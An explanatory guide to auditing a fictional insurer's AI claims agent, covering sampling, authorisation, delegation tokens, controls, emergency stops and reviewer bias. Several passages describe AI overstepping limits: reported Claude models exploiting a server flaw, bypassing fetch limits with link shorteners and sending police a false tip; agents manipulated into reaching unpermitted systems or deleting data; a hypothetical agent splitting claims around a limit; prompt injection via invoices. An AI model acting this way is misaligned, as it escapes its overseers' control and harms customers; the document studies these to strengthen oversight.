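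The examiner must also find out why the error happened. If the agent misread the water-damage clause, the sensible response is to examine all 12,000 claims that depend on it. The FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work to show that it does not affect the rest of the population. An insurer that wanted to call the error a one-off would find this especially hard to show for an agent that repeats its mistakes.

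A sample large enough to support a conclusion about all claims may be too small to support one about a single group. If a tenth of claimants are 75 or over, about 30 of the 299 claims will be theirs, and even if all 30 were decided correctly, the group's error rate could be almost 10%. An auditor could test the half-point limit in the fairness criterion by drawing 598 valid claims from older claimants. If all 598 were decided correctly, the error rate for older claimants is probably below 0.5%, in which case it can't exceed any other group's by more than half a point.

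### Weighting the sample by money or by harm

Auditors often sample pounds instead of invoices. They choose pounds at random and examine the invoices that contain them, so a £2,000 invoice is 20 times as likely to be examined as a £100 one. This directs the work towards the items that could overstate the accounts most.

The sample-size formula still applies, with p now the proportion of pounds. The FRC asked the seven firms how many items they would test in a high-risk population worth £31.5 million, with a performance materiality of £1.2 million and no other evidence to rely on. Their tools gave between 71 and 79 items. The tolerable proportion is £1.2 million out of £31.5 million, or 3.8%, and the formula gives 78 items at 95% confidence.

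For the claims agent, weighting the sample by money paid would be a good way to find overpayments, but it would miss wrongful refusals because a refused claim has a payment of zero and would never be selected. Weighting by the amount claimed would allow refused claims to be selected, but a refused £400 boiler repair would still get a fifth of the weight of a £2,000 sofa claim.

The examiner could weight claims by potential harm instead. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 emergency heating repairs a year. A simple random sample of 299 claims would include one or two of them. If the examiner gives each one the weight of 20 ordinary claims when drawing the sample, it would include about 27. To estimate the overall error rate, the examiner then has to reverse the weighting by counting an error in one of these claims as a twentieth of an ordinary error.

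The examiner has no market price against which to check the figure of 20. The board should agree the weights before testing begins, preferably with advice from people who know how losing heating affects a frail claimant.

### Reperformance

In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the organisation has already carried out. For example, the auditor might reconcile the bank statement with the ledger and check whether the result matches the organisation's.

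With an AI system, reperformance can also mean running the system again. Compact suggests feeding its fictional lending system applications that it has already processed, to check that it produces the same scores and decisions, and calculating the results manually for a sample. The manual calculations are closer to what an auditor does, and they can catch mistakes that the system would repeat. If the claims agent misreads the water-damage clause, it will probably refuse the same claims again, and the rerun will show no discrepancy.

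Rerunning decisions is still useful for finding those that depend on chance. The examiner would need the model version, instructions and memory from the day of the decision, including the note about the plumber's invoices. If the agent originally refused a claim but pays it in six of ten reruns, the refusal was partly due to chance. The specialists still have to decide which answer was right.

Compact also suggests that the auditor build a reference model and look for discrepancies between its outputs and those of the audited model. This can find suspicious cases with little effort, although two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

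### Confirmation from outside parties

Auditors ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance, and ask the company's customers to confirm what they owe. The company's managers cannot easily manipulate a reply sent directly to the auditor. The FRC requires auditors to consider using such confirmations.

For the claims agent, the insurer's bank could confirm the payments, the model's supplier could confirm which version it provided on which dates, and repair firms could confirm that they issued the invoices. Confirmation from repair firms may become more important as generative AI makes it easier to forge an invoice or a photograph of damage. Under current auditing standards, auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. The AUASB reports that the IAASB wants to remove that wording, though auditors would not have to authenticate every document.

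Claimants can confirm facts, such as when a leak began or whether a refusal letter arrived. They are poor judges of whether the policy covers the leak, because most want the claim to be paid. Missing replies are also a problem, because a claimant who went into hospital after being refused a boiler repair is less likely to reply than one who was only annoyed. Under the FRC's sampling standard, the examiner would look for another way to check each case without a reply, and would count the case as an error if there was no other way.

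### Comparing the figures with expectations

In an analytical procedure, an auditor can estimate a hotel's revenue from the number of rooms, the occupancy rate and the average price, then investigate if the accounts show something very different. The IAASB's draft would require auditors who use such a procedure as direct evidence to form an expectation precise enough to reveal a misstatement, and to investigate differences above a threshold no higher than performance materiality.

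Precision matters for the claims agent too. Suppose human handlers refused 20% of all claims but paid nearly all those for gradual water damage. If the agent now refuses all 12,000 of these, the refusal rate for gradual water damage rises from almost zero to 100%, but the overall rate rises only to about 23%, which managers could attribute to more fraud or a bad winter.

A comparison like this takes little work and covers every claim, but it is reliable only if the expectation is sound. If the human handlers also misread the clause, the agent's figures will look normal. When auditors address a serious risk without testing controls, the FRC requires them to test individual items as well as compare totals.

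### Testing all 400,000 decisions

Software can apply the same check to every decision the agent made. It can look for payments above £2,000, claims under lapsed policies, duplicate payments, and decisions on types of claim outside the mandate. This removes the risk that a sample happens to miss a problem.

A complete check is particularly useful for testing management's statement about authorisation, because that statement covers every claim. Even if a sample of 299 contained no unauthorised decisions, there could still be almost 4,000 of them overall. A complete check could find a single one, if the records are complete and the mandate is precise enough to turn into rules.

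Software cannot directly check whether a decision was right, because it has no correct answer to compare it with. The examiner might use another AI model to decide every claim again. Suppose the agent decides 400,000 claims and gets 4,000 wrong, and the second model catches 90% of the errors but also flags 2% of the good decisions. It will flag 3,600 real errors and 7,920 good decisions. An examiner who counted every disagreement as an error would report an error rate of 2.9%, when the real rate is 1%.

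Even if the specialists reviewed all 11,520 flagged claims and found the 3,600 errors, the examiner would still need to know how many errors the second model had missed. If the specialists checked 299 of the 388,480 unflagged claims and found no errors, the unflagged claims could still contain nearly 3,900, enough to take the total well past the board's limit of 4,000. The second model is good at finding cases to investigate, but the examiner still needs a large sample of claims whose correct answers have been established independently.

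Some firms in the FRC's review are using less sampling as data analysis improves, and one imagined sampling becoming a "last resort". But even these firms expected to keep sampling often, because many companies' data is not good enough for data analysis to replace it.

### Written representations, working papers and review

Auditors ask managers to confirm important matters in writing, including that they have handed over all the relevant information. The claims examiner should ask the insurer's managers to sign a statement that they have disclosed every version of the agent, every place where it operates, all known incidents and all internal test results, including the bad ones. A signature is weak evidence by itself, and the FRC does not let auditors accept unpersuasive evidence because they believe the managers are honest. A refusal to sign is also evidence, and may be more informative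 than a signature.

Working papers record what the auditor did and why. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work should be able to understand its significant judgements from them. For the claims agent, the papers would include the selected claims, how the examiner drew them, the system version behind each decision, and the specialists' answers before any discussion of disagreements. They should also give the reasons for the 50% control risk, since that figure reduced the sample. The FRC found audit teams that had relied on other work to justify a smaller sample, usually without explaining why. Some had tested too few items to support a conclusion.

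Before the examiner issues a report, a senior colleague from outside the team should challenge the main judgements. This reviewer needs to understand the statistics as well as the paperwork. Some of the firms in the FRC's review initially struggled to explain how their sampling methods came from statistical models, partly because they had developed the methods so long ago. In November 2026, the IAASB introduced its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* for firms that use AI tools in audits and other assurance work. If the examiner used a second model to check the 400,000 decisions, the reviewer should ask how often that model was wrong and how the examiner established this.

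## Authorisation: was the system entitled to decide?

An organisation needs three things before a machine is entitled to decide. The first is legal power, meaning that the law lets the organisation make this kind of decision and use a machine to make it. The second is an internal grant, in which someone with the authority to do so gives the task to the system. For the claims agent, that is the board's mandate. The third is technical permission, which is whatever the software lets the system do.

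Each can exist without the others. The claims agent had technical permission to refuse travel claims from the day the operations manager connected the queue, although the board had not granted it the authority to do so. If the board had granted that authority but the engineers had never connected the queue, the agent couldn't have used it. Legal power can also differ from what staff believe about it. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official thought he needed senior approval to cancel more than A$75,000 of interest, although the law already let him cancel all of it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government approved and built a system to claim debts it had no legal power to claim.

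### Whether the law lets a machine decide

Statutes often give a power to a minister, who cannot personally make thousands of decisions. English law addresses this with the Carltona principle, named after a food company whose factory the government requisitioned in the Second World War. Carltona objected that an official, not the minister, had made the decision. In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was, in law, the minister's own. It reasoned that no minister could attend to everything, and that the minister still answered to Parliament for what officials decided.

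The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* likewise describes officials as deciding on behalf of their Secretary of State. It requires ministerial sign-off for any process in which an algorithm makes a significant decision. But guidance cannot create a legal power, and the Carltona reasoning assumes that an official considers the case, so it is uncertain how far it extends to software. Parliament has sometimes removed this doubt through legislation. For example, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The examiner of a public body should look for a similar provision before relying on Carltona.

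The fictional insurer is a company, so its power to decide claims comes from its contracts with policyholders, and its directors' power to delegate comes from its articles of association. The UK's model articles let directors delegate "to such person or committee" as they think fit, and a claims agent is neither a person nor a committee. A cautious board whose articles use that wording would delegate claims decisions to a named executive and authorise the executive to use the agent. The mandate should record both steps.

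*Pintarich* shows what can happen when no person has considered the matter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 of interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the letter without reading it. It said the office would accept A$839,115.43, a figure it described as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office then pursued him for the remaining interest.

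All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, accepted the payment in full settlement. Two of them still held that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the official had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with technology, and that an agency should not be able to disown its letter by pointing to what its official was thinking. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (Tax Institute, 2018).

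The case does not rule out decisions by machines. The majority called the facts unusual and accepted that their test might not suit every legal question, and Justice Kerr noted that some Australian statutes already let computer programs decide. But an agency that automates under a statute written for people risks sending letters with no legal effect. The dissent seems better suited to automated government, because the majority's test left a taxpayer bearing the cost of the tax office's mistake.

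The insurer would probably find it harder to disown a letter from its agent. Under contract law, the letter's meaning generally depends on what a reasonable recipient would have understood, whatever the sender was thinking. Pintarich also tried to argue contract, but only raised it during the appeal, and the Federal Court of Australia would not consider it.

Robodebt failed because it used average income to establish debts, when entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. An average could not prove that anyone owed money. Between 2015 and 2019, the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, averaging would assign them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight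 on benefits and produce a debt even if they had reported everything correctly.

The government conceded the point in a test case in November 2019. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. An examiner who checked only that the department had approved the scheme would have passed every one of those debts. A Royal Commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Examiners should therefore ask for all the legal advice an organisation received, including any it chose not to follow.

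Reform has been slow. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions in July 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on one in November 2024. A narrower reform begins on 10 December 2026, when amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. Disclosure would not have fixed Robodebt, because the people who received its letters already knew about the debts.

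### When a score is the decision

An organisation can also be wrong about which step is the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a low score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made.

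The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from a supplier, if handlers refuse nearly every claim that scores above 80. UK courts do not have to follow EU judgments made since Brexit, though they may take them into account.

UK law has since moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with new rules, which came into force on 5 February 2026. They cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and are made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The UK government's framework dates from November 2023 and still describes the old restriction, so examiners should not take their legal criteria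 from it.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision is based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health. The organisation then needs the person's explicit consent, unless the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

Suppose a claimant tells the claims agent that she has lung disease and needs her boiler repaired quickly. If the agent takes that into account, as one would hope, its decision rests partly on health data and the stricter conditions apply. The examiner therefore has to find out both which claims the agent decided and what information it used.

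### Turning the mandate into permissions

Certavixx Technologies says the organisation should define a system's purpose, its permitted and prohibited actions, its financial limits, the data and tools it may use, and when it needs human approval. Auditors and business staff as well as engineers should be able to understand the definition. The insurer's mandate should also record who granted it, when it starts and when it ends.

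Engineers have to translate the mandate from a board minute into something a payment system can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with digital tokens. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar.

One token identifies the person delegating the task and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to both, lists what the agent may do, and carries the delegator's digital signature. It should also have an expiry time or an address where other services can check whether the delegator has revoked it. When the claims agent requests a payment, the payment system can check all of this before releasing the money.

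The signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but not that the issuer had the right to delegate. The operations manager could have signed a technically valid token for travel claims without having the right to delegate decisions about them.

The agent also needs its own identity. If it shares a login with the claims handlers, nobody can later establish who approved a payment. Under the principle of least privilege, it should have only the permissions its task requires.

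South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "settle contents claims", from limits on resources, such as which databases the agent can read. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably. Task limits written in plain language depend on the model's interpretation. The model may misinterpret them, and an attacker may be able to change its interpretation by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. South and colleagues recommend enforcing resource limits in software and using a language model to translate plain instructions into formal rules, which a person then checks. They leave open how reliably a model can translate them.

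Some limits on an agent's authority are hard to turn into rules that software can enforce. The insurer could program its letter system to block any refusal of an emergency heating repair until a handler approves it. But if the agent itself decides which claims are emergencies and misses one, the refusal will go out without approval. South and colleagues also warn against asking for approval too often, because people start granting it without checking.

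In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to AI agents, including how to identify them, authorise them and audit their actions. The paper sets no requirements, so an examiner could not use it as criteria.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

Suppose the claims agent sends its payment requests to a second agent, which serves the whole company and can pay up to £50,000. If the payments agent checks only its own limit, the claims agent can get £3,500 paid by requesting it. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide powers uses them on behalf of a requester that lacks them.

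The usual remedy is to attach the original grant to every request. Each agent in the chain can pass on no more authority than it received. The payments agent would then check the request against the £2,000 limit and reject it. If the board withdraws the original grant, every grant derived from it should also end.

Agents from different organisations also need to verify each other. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent submitting treatment details to an insurer's agent. Without verification, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name. The fictional insurer would face the same risk if repair firms used agents to send invoices.

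### Tracing decisions to a grant

To test management's statement that the agent was authorised, the examiner draws a sample of actions from payment records and outgoing letters. For each action, the examiner establishes which agent acted and when, then retrieves the mandate and the token as they stood at that time. The examiner also traces the grant of authority from the person who issued the token up to the executive, the board and the source of the board's own power.

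Four sampled actions might give these results:

| Action | Records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid £640 for a stolen bicycle on 14 February | Mandate for contents claims in force; token valid | Authorised |
| Refused a travel claim on 20 March | Agent had access to the queue; no mandate for travel | Unauthorised |
| Paid £900 for a carpet on 2 July | Mandate in force; token expired on 30 June | Within the mandate, but the payment system accepted an expired token |
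| Paid £1,200 for a garden shed on 28 September | Board extended the mandate to outbuildings on 1 October | Unauthorised at the time |

The board may be able to ratify the shed payment afterwards, which would settle matters with the claimant. The payment would still be an exception in the examiner's report, because management's statement refers to the mandate in force on the day. If someone suspends the agent's authority at 17:00, and a payment it approved at 16:58 leaves the bank at 17:03, the payment is authorised only if the mandate treats the approval, rather than the transfer, as the decision.

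The sample is for work that a software check of all 400,000 decisions does badly, such as interpreting an ambiguous clause or finding out whether the person who signed a grant had the power to do so.

### Two payments of £1,500

In September a burst pipe ruins a claimant's carpet and sofa. She submits two claims three days apart, and the agent pays £1,500 on each. Neither payment exceeds £2,000, but the agent has committed the insurer to £3,000 for one burst pipe without asking anyone.

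Whether it was entitled to do so depends on whether the limit applies to each claim or to each event. Management's statement covers amounts "up to £2,000" for each claim, but does not address one event that produces two claims. If the board wanted to cap spending on any one event, the mandate should limit total payments arising from that event to £2,000, whichever agent makes them. The examiner should raise this before testing starts.

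Under the stricter wording, a search for single payments above £2,000 would miss the breach. The examiner would have to group payments by policy, address, bank account, and date and cause of damage, then add up each group. Grouping all payments on one policy within 30 days would also be sensible, because a claimant might give two different dates for the same leak. Some groups will contain separate, legitimate claims, such as a theft followed by a flood, so a person has to read the files.

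A random sample would be a poor substitute. If the year's 400,000 decisions include 40 such pairs, a sample of 299 has only about a 6% chance of containing any of the 80 payments. Even if it did, the examiner would see an ordinary payment of £1,500 unless they also looked at the claimant's other claims.

The examiner also needs to know who split the claim. The claimant may have received the two invoices on different days, or a fraudster may have learned where the limit is. It would be more worrying if the agent had received a single £3,000 claim and split it to get the money through, because the agent would then be working around a limit the board had set. The insurer can prevent all three by having the payment system keep a running total for each event.

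### Powers that nobody granted

Tracing an agent's actions reveals only the powers it used. To find the rest, the examiner lists everything the agent can do and looks for a grant of authority for each item.

Suppose the agent's account belongs to a group called Claims Operations. In May an administrator gives everyone in the group, including the agent, the right to change customers' bank details. The agent never uses this right, so no sample of its actions would reveal it. But a fraudster who hid instructions in an invoice might get the agent to redirect a payment.

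The list has to include permissions that the agent inherits from groups or can reach through other agents. It should also cover the whole year, because a list taken on 31 December would miss the travel queue if someone had disconnected it in November.

Other powers come with general-purpose tools such as web browsers, and may not appear on any list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes how Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because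 the company withheld some details.

A Claude model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a form for sending the police tips about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company said its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model sent an invented tip, and the police flagged it as spam.

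A list of prohibitions permits whatever its author failed to think of. A mandate that lists permitted actions is safer, and the examiner can trace each action to an item on the list, but the agent will stop more often to ask about harmless things.

The link-shortening cases also count against South and colleagues' view that structured permissions provide verifiable guarantees. A restriction guarantees only what it checks, so if a filter checks the address an agent requests but not where that address leads, a shortened link may get past it. The examiner should therefore read the insurer's settings and also try to get round the restrictions in a copy of the live system.

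### When the approved use changes

Erpenbach warns in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system may keep its approval, documentation and place on the risk register while its role changes. For example, a company might adopt a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank or screen them.

Suppose the insurer has a separate tool that summarises travel claims and suggests an outcome to the handlers. In January the handlers read each file and decide. In June someone improves the software so that it sorts the queue by suggested outcome and drafts the refusal letters, and by autumn the handlers mostly press "send". The refusals still pass the tracing test, because each one traces to a handler with authority to refuse claims.

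To detect this, the examiner has to compare the tool's role in the mandate with its role in practice. Useful evidence includes how often handlers reject a suggestion, how long they spend on each file, and which other systems use the tool's output. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because handlers would also agree with a tool that was usually right. If the tool is in effect making the decisions, the insurer may also be breaking data protection law, since it will not have offered claimants the safeguards for automated decisions.

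A supplier's update can have a similar effect overnight. The board approved the claims agent after seeing tests of one model, but the supplier may later replace that model. The examiner can run 1,000 old claims through both versions and should compare the outcomes claim by claim, because matching totals can hide changes. Both versions might refuse 200 claims yet disagree on 60, with 30 changing in each direction. The examiner should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change by chance.

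Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as the one the board approved. Certavixx Technologies proposes reopening the earlier conclusion after a material change, which would catch a supplier's update sooner. The insurer probably needs both, because the travel tool changed too gradually for any single event to stand out.

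Neither proposal specifies how large a change has to be before the approval lapses. The board could set a threshold in the mandate. For example, if an update changes more than 2% of outcomes on a fixed set of test claims, beyond what chance explains, the agent's authority would be suspended until a named executive renews it. Without such a clause, the old mandate would still cover the updated agent, and the examiner would have to report its decisions as authorised even though the board had never seen a test of the model that made them.

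## Control: could people and software stop or correct it?

A clause that suspends the agent's authority after a bad update is useful only if someone notices the update and can stop the agent. An organisation may be unable to enforce even a careful mandate, so the examiner has to test the controls as well as read the board's minutes.

A preventive control blocks an unwanted decision before it takes effect, as the £2,000 limit should. A detective control reveals one that has already happened, such as an alert when refusals rise sharply. A corrective control stops the damage or puts it right, for example by halting the agent or paying a claimant it wrongly refused. If the insurer detects mistakes but doesn't correct them, it only has a record of them. Correction can come too late, as with the refused boiler repairs, and in such cases the insurer has to rely on prevention.

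### The COSO framework

Many companies organise their controls with a framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which five American professional associations in accounting, finance and auditing fund. The framework dates from 2013 and has five components, which COSO divides into 17 principles. At the insurer, they would look like this:

- **Control environment:** a named executive answers for the agent.
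- **Risk assessment:** staff have worked out which claims it is likely to get wrong.
- **Control activities:** the payment limit, approvals and reviews.
- **Information and communication:** reviewers learn when engineers change the agent's instructions.
- **Monitoring activities:** someone checks that the other controls still work.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies the framework to systems like the claims agent. It recommends treating prompts and thresholds as controlled settings, with version histories, approvals and a way to roll back. It also recommends that the people who configure a system not review its output. For automated transactions, including insurance claims, COSO suggests letting the system proceed alone only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold, and sending the rest to a person.

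The same guidance warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, which weakens the threshold as a control. An agent that misreads the water-damage clause might report high confidence on all 12,000 claims, so none would reach a person. The examiner should therefore sample both high-confidence and low-confidence decisions and check that the high-confidence ones contain fewer errors.

COSO also suggests that "control failure" may need redefining for probabilistic systems, with tolerances on several measures instead of a single pass or fail. This suits the agent's judgements, since the board already accepts 10 errors in 1,000. Tolerances would be a mistake for the emergency stop or the payment limit, which are conventional software and should work every time.

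In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team's tool for finding contract clauses did well on clean files but badly on scanned faxes, so the team sent doubtful faxes to people. When quarterly monitoring later showed that a supplier's update had made the tool worse, the team reversed the update within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a fault running for three months, during which the claims agent would decide 100,000 claims.

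### Design at a date and operation over a period

Accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report on a company's controls. In a Type 1 report, the accountant concludes whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also concludes whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the tests performed and their results.

Suppose the insurer's emergency stop is well designed and an examiner issues a clean Type 1 report on it as at 31 March. In June the software update breaks the stop's connection to the payment queue. A director who reads the March report in December would have no reason to suspect this. A Type 2 report covering all of 2026 should disclose it.

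Operating effectiveness is hard to test when nobody has needed the control. The insurer can create evidence by running drills, but 12 monthly drills without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. The examiner can get stronger evidence by combining the drills with the record of software changes. If the stop worked on 1 May and 1 June and nobody changed anything connected to it in between, it very probably worked throughout May. If nobody ran a drill between the June update and December, the examiner has no basis for saying that staff could halt payments "throughout 2026".

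### The main controls and the evidence for each

An action limit should be enforced by the payment system, not left to the model's instructions. The examiner should submit a claim for £2,001 and also obtain the list of payments that the system blocked. An empty list could mean that the agent never tried to exceed the limit or that the limit was switched off. The history of changes to the limit would help to show which.

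An approval point makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a particular action, such as refusing an emergency heating repair. An examiner can use time stamps to prove that approval came before the refusal letter went out. To find refusals that should have gone to a person but never did, which time stamps cannot show, the examiner can search the other refusals for mentions of boilers or hot water and have a specialist read those files.

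Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action, such as a payment. The examiner confirms that two different people gave the approvals, tries to complete a payment with one login, and checks whether an administrator could give one person both roles. Two copies of the same model should not count as two approvers, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Most of the other evidence depends on logs, although logs don't prevent anything themselves. A good test is to pick 30 decisions and try to reconstruct each one from the log alone, including the model version, the documents and tools the agent used, and any approval. The examiner should also try to alter a log entry using the agent's account, which ought to be impossible.

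An alert may work as designed and still miss the problem. One set to fire when the overall refusal rate passes 25% would not fire if the agent refused every water-damage claim, because that would raise the rate only to about 23%. A separate alert for each type of claim would fire within days. The examiner can feed a known fault into a copy of the system, route the alert to the duty staff and time their response. The examiner can also check the year's complaints for problems that customers found and the alerts missed.

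The examiner wants unannounced drills of the emergency stop, some at night, that halt queued payments as well as new decisions. At 1,100 decisions a day, the agent would make about 11 more in the 15 minutes given in management's statement. It would make 7,700 in a week if a fault went unnoticed, so faster detection would usually help more than a faster stop. Stopping the agent also stops legitimate payments. If the insurer has kept ten handlers, they can clear about 200 of the 1,100 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog would grow by about 900 a day and delay claims such as boiler repairs. The drill should therefore include handing the work to people.

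To check that errors were reversed, the examiner first traces confirmed errors to corrected payments at the bank. Management promised to correct every confirmed error within five working days, so the deadline doesn't apply to an error that nobody confirms. The examiner should also check whether staff looked for other people harmed by the same fault.

Appeals correct only the errors that people challenge. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, even a perfect appeals team will leave the other nine without their money. The examiner can check whether refusal letters explain how to appeal, whether the person deciding the appeal has the power to overturn the agent's decision, and how long claimants waited. A low appeal rate is weak evidence of good decisions, so the specialists should also examine refusals that nobody appealed.

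### What the Financial Stability Board recommends for agents

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) includes most of these controls under human oversight, the tenth of its 12 practices. Firms would give each agent its own identifier, define which actions it may never take and which need approval, and record its key steps and the tools it used. For financial transactions, the draft suggests audit trails, and human approval or dual authorisation above a set value. It also suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the transaction.

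The claims agent instructs payments itself, so the insurer would have to justify departing from that last suggestion. It could cite the £2,000 cap, provided the cap works and covers split claims.

The draft describes oversight as ranging from a person approving every decision to a person setting limits and intervening when necessary. Its example of approving every decision is a health insurance claim. Approving all 400,000 of the insurer's claims at five minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, the work of roughly 21 full-time staff. Five minutes is less than a quarter of the time the previous handlers spent on a claim.

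The final report of 15 October kept 12 practices. It called for the risk-based triggers for approval and for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now wants firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of the agent as a colleague may expect it to question an absurd instruction.

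DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case study of a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found these problems before relying on the agents.

The practices are voluntary, and the FSB calls them a menu. Before reporting that the insurer "complies with the FSB", an examiner would have to establish which practices it had adopted and in what form. Regulators also differ in emphasis. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person in the loop. An accountable executive has a reason to build good controls, but someone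 still has to catch bad refusals.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, but it still dropped from 82% to 46%.

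Explanations may not help people correct a machine's mistakes. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Some received recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

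Reviewers may also fail to filter out discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, recommendations from one that was not, or none at all. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

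These were experiments, and a claims reviewer who sees the same kinds of file every day might do better, or might pay less attention. But the results show that an examiner cannot assume a qualified person will spot an error.

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about oversight that often prove wrong. The examiner could test each of them at the insurer:

| Wrong assumption | A test at the insurer |
| --- | --- |
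| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | Submit blurred photographs and handwritten invoices |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Submit contradictory documents and count the handovers |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Hide the agent's answer from some reviewers |
| A supervised decision is not automated | Measure how often reviewers depart from the agent's answer |
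| Reviewers have the authority to disagree | Find out what happened to those who did |
| People and machines work better together | Compare error rates before and after review |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Time a reviewer reversing a refusal |
| Explanations improve oversight | Test reviewers with and without them |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Measure the agent's errors before anyone corrects them |
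| Reviewers know what to do | Give several reviewers the same difficult file |
| Reviewers are able to do it | Compare results at the start and end of a shift |
| Reviewers' intentions fit the role | Read their performance targets |

The supporting cases in the EDPS paper are mostly well-known failures, so they cannot show how often oversight fails, but they do show how an organisation can undermine its own reviewers. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. Under Robodebt, targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed, and many notices went out without proper review.

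### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

If reviewers agree with the agent 98% of the time, that figure alone cannot show whether they are still reading the files. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate such patterns, and an examiner can do so by planting errors in the files to see whether reviewers catch them.

The claims specialists take 100 claims whose correct answers they have established and attach a wrong decision to each, with the kind of explanation the agent would normally give. They mix these files into the ordinary review queue over several weeks without telling the reviewers which they are. The planted files should be rare, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in every third file will stay alert. At two in every 100 files, the test needs a queue of 5,000. The examiner must also make sure that no planted decision can reach a real customer.

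Suppose the reviewers catch 62 of the 100. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 72%, and Edwin Wilson's slightly more accurate method gives 52% to 71%. The result would support a claim that reviewers catch at least half of such errors and refute a claim that they catch three-quarters, but the examiner could not tell from it whether they catch 65%. The examiner would need about 360 planted errors to narrow the interval to five points either side.

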